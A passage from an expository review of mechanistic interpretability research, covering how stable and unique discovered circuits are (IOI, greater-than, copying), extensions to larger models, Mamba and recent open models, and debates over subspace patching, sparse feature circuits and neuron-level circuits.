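The GPT-2 circuits for IOI had about 20 edges. Two circuits of that size with an index of 0.67 share 16 edges, and each has four that the other lacks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap samples, for calling a circuit stable, and the IOI circuit falls short of that.

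Resampling the same prompts surprisingly changed the circuits more than writing new ones did, so the experiments evidently differed in some other way. Llama's IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment, but on only 15% in the experiment with new prompts. A circuit that disagrees with the model on 66% of prompts doesn't explain the behaviour, so we can learn little about the model from its instability. GPT-2's IOI circuits disagreed with the model on only 11% of prompts, which makes their index of 0.67 more informative. GPT-2's circuits for subject–verb agreement had a perfect index of 1.00, but they consisted of a single edge.

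The researchers also patched each edge of GPT-2 small directly, on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its average effect. With EAP, it often exceeded the average. Averaging over many prompts removes most of this variation. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the average leaves the estimated average effect uncertain by about 5%, which is enough to reorder edges with similar scores but shouldn't displace the strongest ones.

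Results for greater-than in GPT-2 fit this explanation. The researchers varied the sample and several search settings at once, which produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The edges from MLP 10 to the logits and from MLP 9 to MLP 10 appeared in about 90% of the circuits, and both belong to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced by hand. Most of the other edges appeared much less often. The Jaccard index weights all edges equally, so it can make a circuit with a stable core look unreliable.

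Changing the method can produce an almost entirely different circuit for the same task. On IOI in GPT-2, the usual version of EAP-IG returned 20 edges, while a version that blends internal activations instead of inputs returned five. The two circuits shared one edge, but their predictions differed from the full model's about equally often, on 11% and 10% of prompts.

Better scoring can reduce some of the variation between samples. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope by the total change in an activation, as if the activation moved at a steady rate from one prompt's value to the other's. Wu and colleagues instead weight each slope by how far the activation moves during that step:

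score = Σ *g*(*k*) · (*a*(*k* + 1) − *a*(*k*)), summed over steps *k*,

where *a*(*k*) is the activation at step *k* and *g*(*k*) is the slope there. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, with slopes of 2 and 10. EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 10)/2 = 6. The new method, CEAP, gives 2 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.8, because the steep slope applies to only a tenth of the change.

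Wu and colleagues tested CEAP and EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 prompts, keeping each template separate. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and were similarly faithful.

### Several perfect explanations

More data can't help us choose between explanations that would all fit it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

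They first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and then for ways to read the neurons in each part as logic gates. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry each algorithm's intermediate values. They checked these matches with interchange interventions, the test that Geiger and colleagues had applied to BERT.

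The explanation was not unique, whether the search started from circuits or from algorithms. Several parts of the network computed XOR perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. Both candidate algorithms also matched the network perfectly, each in more than one place.

One neuron can support two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true, and 2 when both are true. If we count anything above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes OR. If we count only values above 1.5, it computes AND. Both descriptions fit its activations, and either gate can be part of a circuit that computes XOR.

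XOR has only four possible inputs, so there is little data to rule out a wrong interpretation. IOI has far more prompts, which should eliminate many candidates. But GPT-2 also has many more subgraphs, and researchers accept circuits that match it imperfectly. The XOR result shows that the usual tests can't guarantee a unique explanation, but we can't use it to estimate how many circuits would pass those tests for IOI in GPT-2. Méloux and colleagues also question whether uniqueness is always necessary. Any explanation that works may be good enough for predicting or changing a model's behaviour, while someone who wants to understand the model may need stricter criteria.

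### Alternatives within the circuit

Backup components are one source of alternative circuits. When either of two edges is enough, as in the OR example from earlier, a circuit can be faithful with only one of them. A model with ten such pairs would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally small and faithful circuits. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, argue that these partly detected OR gates are a major reason circuits are incomplete and vary between runs. ACDC's choice of edge depends on its search order, and edge pruning's choice depends on the starting values of its masks.

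They solve this by running every search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. As in the earlier example, noising finds AND gates and denoising finds OR gates. Both can find edges whose effects add up, which the researchers call ADDER gates. They therefore label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The complete circuit contains all three kinds.

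One test of the AND, OR and ADDER labels, run on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, compared removing one edge into a component with removing two. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one. The OR gates nearly always joined heads with the same role in the IOI circuit, which fits what Wang and colleagues found about backup heads. The AND gates usually joined heads with different roles.

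The labels depend partly on where the researchers set the cutoff for each search. If an additive edge just passes the cutoff with noising and just misses it with denoising, the method mislabels it AND. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the two circuits about the same number of edges.

To test whether the combined method is more consistent, they ran each search with 30 random seeds, compared the resulting circuits in pairs, and counted the edges that appeared in only one circuit of each pair. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, adding denoising lowered this count by 22 for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for edge pruning. For the greater-than task, the reductions were 24, 4 and 98. These are modest improvements, since two circuits of that size can differ by up to 2,000 edges. The paper gives only the reductions, so we can't tell how much variation remained.

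Knocking out the combined circuit also did more damage than knocking out the ordinary one, as expected if the combined circuit includes more of the backups. But the two circuits were about equally faithful, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits so far are mostly theoretical.

### Many subgraphs, one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits that look different can do the same thing. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models, in which a sequence such as "A B C D" appears earlier in the prompt and the model must continue "A B C" with "D". They made four sets of prompts that differed in how often their tokens appeared in the training data, plus a mixed control set, and ran ACDC three times on each set.

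The circuits differed between sets, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. A researcher who compared only their edges might conclude that Pythia has special machinery for rare tokens. Several results count against this:

- Edges that appeared in only one set's circuits also helped on the other sets.
- In every model larger than 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
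- Interchange interventions showed that the model's internal representations could replace one another across frequency sets.
- Repeated searches on the same set also returned different edges, and these circuits did the task in the same way.

A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. One rule was to copy a token from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised pair. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components, and the tests correctly found different circuits with different functions.

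These results are convincing evidence that token frequency doesn't change how Pythia does the copying task, apart from possible small effects. The smallest difference in accuracy the tests could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests also didn't check for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

But the copying prompts always have the same structure, so the study doesn't test changes in wording like those in the IOI experiments. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running each circuit in every condition before claiming that two mechanisms differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* did this, and the circuits for names and letters each failed on the other's prompts. The two studies are compatible, because the mechanism may depend on the form of the sentence but not on how common the tokens are.

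Papers that refer to "the IOI circuit" suggest that the model has one particular set of edges to find. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues defend a weaker claim. They accept that ACDC returns one of many interchangeable subgraphs, and claim only that these subgraphs carry out the same computation. That is a reasonable way to define a mechanism, but transfer tests alone can't establish that the computation is the same. Two halves of an OR gate could each produce the right answer on every prompt while computing it differently. The interchange interventions are better evidence because they test what the internal representations do, not just whether the final answer is right.

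A failed transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate either. The original IOI circuit matched GPT-2 badly when "Mary" appeared more than once, but adding a few edges into the same heads fixed most of the mismatch. The circuits for names and letters might also share most of their steps. Researchers could test this by patching the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads from letter prompts into name prompts, as Wang and colleagues did between sentences with different names. If the Name Movers then attended less to the name in the position indicated by the letter prompt, the two kinds of prompt would share at least that step, even if the searches returned different edges.

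## Does the approach extend to larger models and finer parts?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments on GPT-2 small that treat each attention head or MLP layer as one unit. Current models are far larger, and a single head can do several jobs. Researchers have therefore looked for the same heads in other tasks, for similar circuits in other models, and for useful units smaller than a head.

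### The same heads in another task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) repeated the IOI analysis in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, and found all the classes of head that Wang and colleagues had described. The main difference was in the negative heads. In GPT-2 small they lower the correct name's logit, but GPT-2 medium's head 19.1 attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit instead. In path patching, head 19.1 contributed more to the logit difference than any other head.

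They then tried a task without names. The prompt gives one solved example, lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's colour. GPT-2 medium solves this much as it solves IOI. Duplicate Token and Induction Heads detect that "pencil" has occurred before, other heads move this information to the end of the prompt, and the Name Movers copy a colour. Unlike in IOI, where the model has to avoid the repeated name, the repetition here identifies the object whose colour it needs.

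If each circuit is made up of the top 2% of heads for its task, the two circuits contain 32 different heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) are in both. Only IOI uses the three S-Inhibition Heads and head 19.1, and only the colour task uses three "content gatherers", which attend to the object in the question. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap this much. In GPT-2 medium, only three of the 18 components in the greater-than circuit are also in the IOI circuit.

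GPT-2 medium got 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always named one of the three colours offered. The S-Inhibition Heads were active, but they attended to all the colours, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

This intervention isn't a practical way to improve a model, because the experimenter has to know the wrong answers in advance. Head 19.1 also lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours largely supplies the answer. Changing only the S-Inhibition Heads is a more informative test. Accuracy still rose to 81.5%, and the Name Movers attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The link between the two classes of head evidently works for colours as well as names. The researchers speculate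 that GPT-2 medium doesn't use this link without the intervention because the information about which object to look up arrives too late.

The two tasks shared fewer individual heads in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task, five were the same for both tasks in GPT-2 large and none were in GPT-2 XL. Several of XL's IOI heads still acted as movers on the colour task, so the roles carried over better than the particular heads did.

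Circuits may also share heads only because their tasks share a last step. In GPT-2 medium's circuit for naming a country's capital, four of the 16 components also appear in the other two circuits, and all four are among the circuit's seven movers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises the same difficulty about two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no", and warns against assuming that components will or won't be reused in a new setting.

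### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Small models can do IOI, so studying it can't show whether circuit analysis works on abilities that only large models have. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied one such ability, giving the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, but reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. The smaller model seems to know some of the answers but to be unable to connect them to their letters.

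Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads. Because the logits are a sum over components, one run per prompt was enough to calculate each component's direct contribution. Thirty-two heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the total positive contribution to the correct answer letter. Patching the activations of all 45 from one question into another transferred most of the model's performance.

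The most interesting of these are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right answer's letter and copy it, much as Name Movers copy a name. Their queries depend on earlier heads that attend to the text of the right answer. Other heads in the group attend about equally to all four letters, or mostly to one particular letter regardless of which answer is right.

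Lieberum and colleagues also asked what information the correct letter heads use to find the letter. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in the list. If so, changing the labels shouldn't matter. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads appeared to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla did the task badly. The heads therefore use place in the list as only part of their information.

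The study shows that the methods can be run on a model as large as Chinchilla, but it mainly explains the last step of the task. The researchers deliberately left out how the model knows which answer is right, and they only sketched the earlier part of the circuit. They also had no good explanation for why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects.

### Heads that change jobs during training

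In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed IOI, greater-than and two other tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

Models of different sizes developed the same kinds of head at similar times. Most had Induction Heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and Name Movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion. But individual heads didn't always keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 lost its role as a successor head while head 11.0 took on more of that role. The model's performance stayed roughly stable throughout.

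Tigges and colleagues checked whether the IOI procedure itself had changed by measuring how much each step depended on the expected heads. For example, they divided the effect of the S-Inhibition Heads on the Name Movers by the effect of all earlier heads on the Name Movers. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. No score changed dramatically when individual heads swapped roles. A description of the steps made at 20 billion tokens would therefore still be correct at 40 billion, even though a list of head numbers could be out of date.

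Unlike the larger models, the 160-million-parameter model doesn't use Duplicate Token Heads. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and circuit size of 0.72 for IOI and 0.9 for greater-than.

The evidence for a stable procedure covers only IOI. For greater-than, Tigges and colleagues tracked induction and successor heads, but not the MLP layers that make the comparison. They also don't know how one head takes over from another. All the models come from one family and share the same training data. The tasks are also simple enough for small models, and harder tasks might allow a wider range of solutions.

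### IOI without attention

Mamba is a recurrent language model with no attention heads. Each layer instead carries a hidden state from one token to the next. In simplified form,

h(*t*) = A(*t*) · h(*t* − 1) + B(*t*) · x(*t*) and y(*t*) = C(*t*) · h(*t*) + D · x(*t*),

where x(*t*) is the input at token *t*, h(*t*) is the hidden state and y(*t*) is the output. A sets how much of the old state survives, and B sets what the current token adds. Before this step, a short convolution mixes each token with the ones just before it. The layers still write to a residual stream, so researchers can patch them much as they patch a transformer.

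Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 48-layer version of Mamba with 370 million parameters. Their prompts introduce three friends, say Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, and then say that two of them, Lauren and Isaac, give away a necklace. The correct answer is the friend left out, "Lucas". The model got about 96% right.

Several experiments suggested that layer 39 was important. In one, the researchers stopped every layer from passing task information between tokens, then restored layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Every final set of restored layers included layers 15 and 39, and layer 39 was always the first they restored.

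Layer 39's convolution shifts each name forward by one token before the hidden state stores it. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso subtracted the average vector for one name at that point and added the average for another, the model gave the intended name more than 95% of the time. Vectors from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked poorly in the fourth and fifth positions, where names are repeated. Some earlier layer must therefore already have combined information from different tokens.

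The researchers don't know how the earlier layers do this, what layer 15 contributes, why the names shift, or how the layers after 39 produce the answer. They found where Mamba gathers the information, but not how it identifies the name missing from the second sentence, which is the main part of the task.

### Circuits in recent open models

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared six models on questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?", which all six answered with at least 98% accuracy. They patched each head at the end of the prompt and measured how much of the gap between a "yes" prompt and a "no" prompt the patch restored.

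| Model | Highest-scoring head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the two top heads are in layer 24, and both receive their most important input from head 20.12. One top head feeds a neuron that favours "yes", and the other feeds one that favours "no". Bhardia and colleagues found a similar structure in the other Qwen models, but concluded that Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many heads.

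The scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama, whose top head stands out more than Qwen2.5-7B's. Plots of the residual stream along its two main directions of variation give better evidence for Llama. "Yes" and "no" prompts overlapped in the Qwen models until the layer with the top heads, but in Llama they were already separate by layer 13, two layers before its top head.

Even in Qwen, the top heads may not make the comparison. Heads move information between positions, so the model could compare the numbers at the second number's position and then move the result to the end of the prompt in layer 24. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues found that MLP neurons make a similar comparison in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which fits this reading. Bhardia and colleagues did not trace the circuits in Llama and Gemma further.

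*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) found larger circuits for a less mechanical task, choosing between living and non-living causes. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a word like "engineer", while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for one like "storm". Circuits found with EAP-IG needed 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B to reach 85% faithfulness, and 7% to 13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B.

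Removing just the 20 highest-scoring edges lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in every model. One of the most important edges runs from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, and cutting it removes much of the information about the verb, so the drop doesn't show that 20 edges are enough to do the whole task.

The circuits also transferred unevenly. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the words that counted as answers, the full models were right 84% to 94% of the time, but the circuits were right only 5% to 52% of the time. Each model had got about half of the original prompt pairs wrong, and the researchers discarded those pairs, so the circuits can't explain those errors. It is still unclear what the important MLP layers represent.

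Researchers can also use patching to study reasoning that a model writes out in steps. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) examines the points where a model chooses which premise or rule to use next. At each kind of decision, about 3% of the heads restored most of the normal behaviour. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers and harder to isolate, because many of them each contributed a little.

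### Patching a single direction

Patching a whole head replaces everything it carries. The S-Inhibition Heads, for instance, carry both a name and a position, and researchers may want to change only one of them. They can do this by patching a single direction in the activation. If **v** is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction, then

patched activation = *a* + (*a*′ · **v** − *a* · **v**) **v**,

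where *a* is the original activation and *a*′ is the one from the other prompt. Everything perpendicular to **v** stays the same. To find a suitable direction, a method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to look for one whose patch changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can work for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* using three hidden units:

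H1 = *x*, H2 = 0, H3 = *x*, and output = 0 · H1 + 2 · H2 + 1 · H3.

Only H3 carries the input to the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation for 5, but only along the direction halfway between H1 and H2. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have found where the network stores its input, although it left H3 unchanged. H1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The patch uses the difference in H1 to activate H2, which can affect the output but is normally always zero.

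Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions among the neurons have no effect on the layer's output. On the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They also found a direction in the residual stream that does encode this position, and confirmed this with separate experiments on how the model uses that direction.

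The same problem affects work on factual recall. Patching one direction is roughly equivalent to making a small edit to the layer's weights, and such an edit can change the fact a model recalls by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact in that layer.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that these directions exist but object to calling them illusions. Activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction will usually have a part with no effect on the output. A test for illusions that removes this part and checks whether the patch still works could therefore reject good explanations.

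H3 is obviously the right direction in the copying network, but it fails the test. The part of H3's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

This counterexample depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. If we first rescale it to length 1, the output is 5 again and H3 passes. But the misleading direction between H1 and H2 then passes too, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects that output. The toy network is too small for the rescaled test to distinguish H3 from the misleading direction.

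Wu and colleagues also think the IOI evidence is weak. Patching the MLP directions produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues relied on changes in the logit difference, which can be large without changing which name the model ranks first.

The low success rate makes the IOI case less alarming, but the warning still applies to anyone using patching to explain normal behaviour. H2 is active only when someone intervenes. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that the network instead contains two routes that always cancel, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then need such a pair. Patching the whole layer to check whether it matters is a sensible precaution, though backup components can hide the layer's effect.

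### Circuits made of learned features

Researchers can train a second network to learn many directions at once instead of searching for them one at a time. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of learned vectors, called features, with almost all the weights at zero. A transcoder similarly predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through a set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

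In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits with such features as nodes. They scored each feature with a gradient-based estimate of the effect of patching it, and added an error node for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If a circuit doesn't work without its error nodes, the features don't fully explain the behaviour.

Smaller units also allowed a new application called SHIFT, in which a person looks through the features a classifier uses and removes those that seem irrelevant to its task. Removing them made the classifier generalise better. Marks and colleagues also automated the search and produced circuits for thousands of behaviours that they hadn't chosen by hand.

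The interpretability company Goodfire used learned features to re-examine the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. It trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the input to one MLP layer and help predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder has 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 in total, with an average of 79 active. Its token accuracy was 59%, which presumably means its top prediction matched GPT-2's that often. The features are therefore an imperfect substitute for the MLP layers.

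The researchers started from one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely next tokens, they took the 16 features that contributed most, then measured what those features wrote for about 100 start years. The examples they describe in detail behave quite differently from one another:

- Feature 425104, in layer 8, favours late endings, particularly those above 60, with no clear dependence on the start year. In ordinary text it responds to the later years in passages full of dates, including one in Roman numerals.
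- Feature 407684 raises endings above about 15 and lowers the rest. It also responds to large prices, percentages and measurements.
- Feature 461858 is active only for start years from 6 to 14. It raises endings from about 10 to 30 and lowers later ones.

Goodfire also found features that seem to represent whether a number is odd or even, which Hanna and colleagues had not reported.

Goodfire was surprised that some features ignore the start year, unlike the neurons it took from Hanna and colleagues' study. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because one of that study's most important neurons also ignores the start year, and no single feature or neuron can compute greater-than alone. Feature 461858 has a narrow range partly because the starting prompt used 1711, and other prompts would probably reveal similar features for other years.

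### Back to neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because they believed single neurons mix too many unrelated concepts to be useful units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, uses circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B to challenge this belief.

Earlier comparisons used the numbers in an MLP layer's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. The researchers instead used the neurons' activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, which makes meaningful information more likely to line up with individual neurons, whereas the layer's output has no preferred set of units.

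They then replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching, which removed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features. About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two. The researchers also studied a task in which the model must work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. They found small sets of neurons that link the city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the model's answer.

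Neurons are already part of the model, so there is no second network to train and no reconstruction error to explain. But the main comparison uses short, regular sentences about grammatical number, and a circuit of 200 MLP neurons does not show how attention carries the subject's number to the verb.
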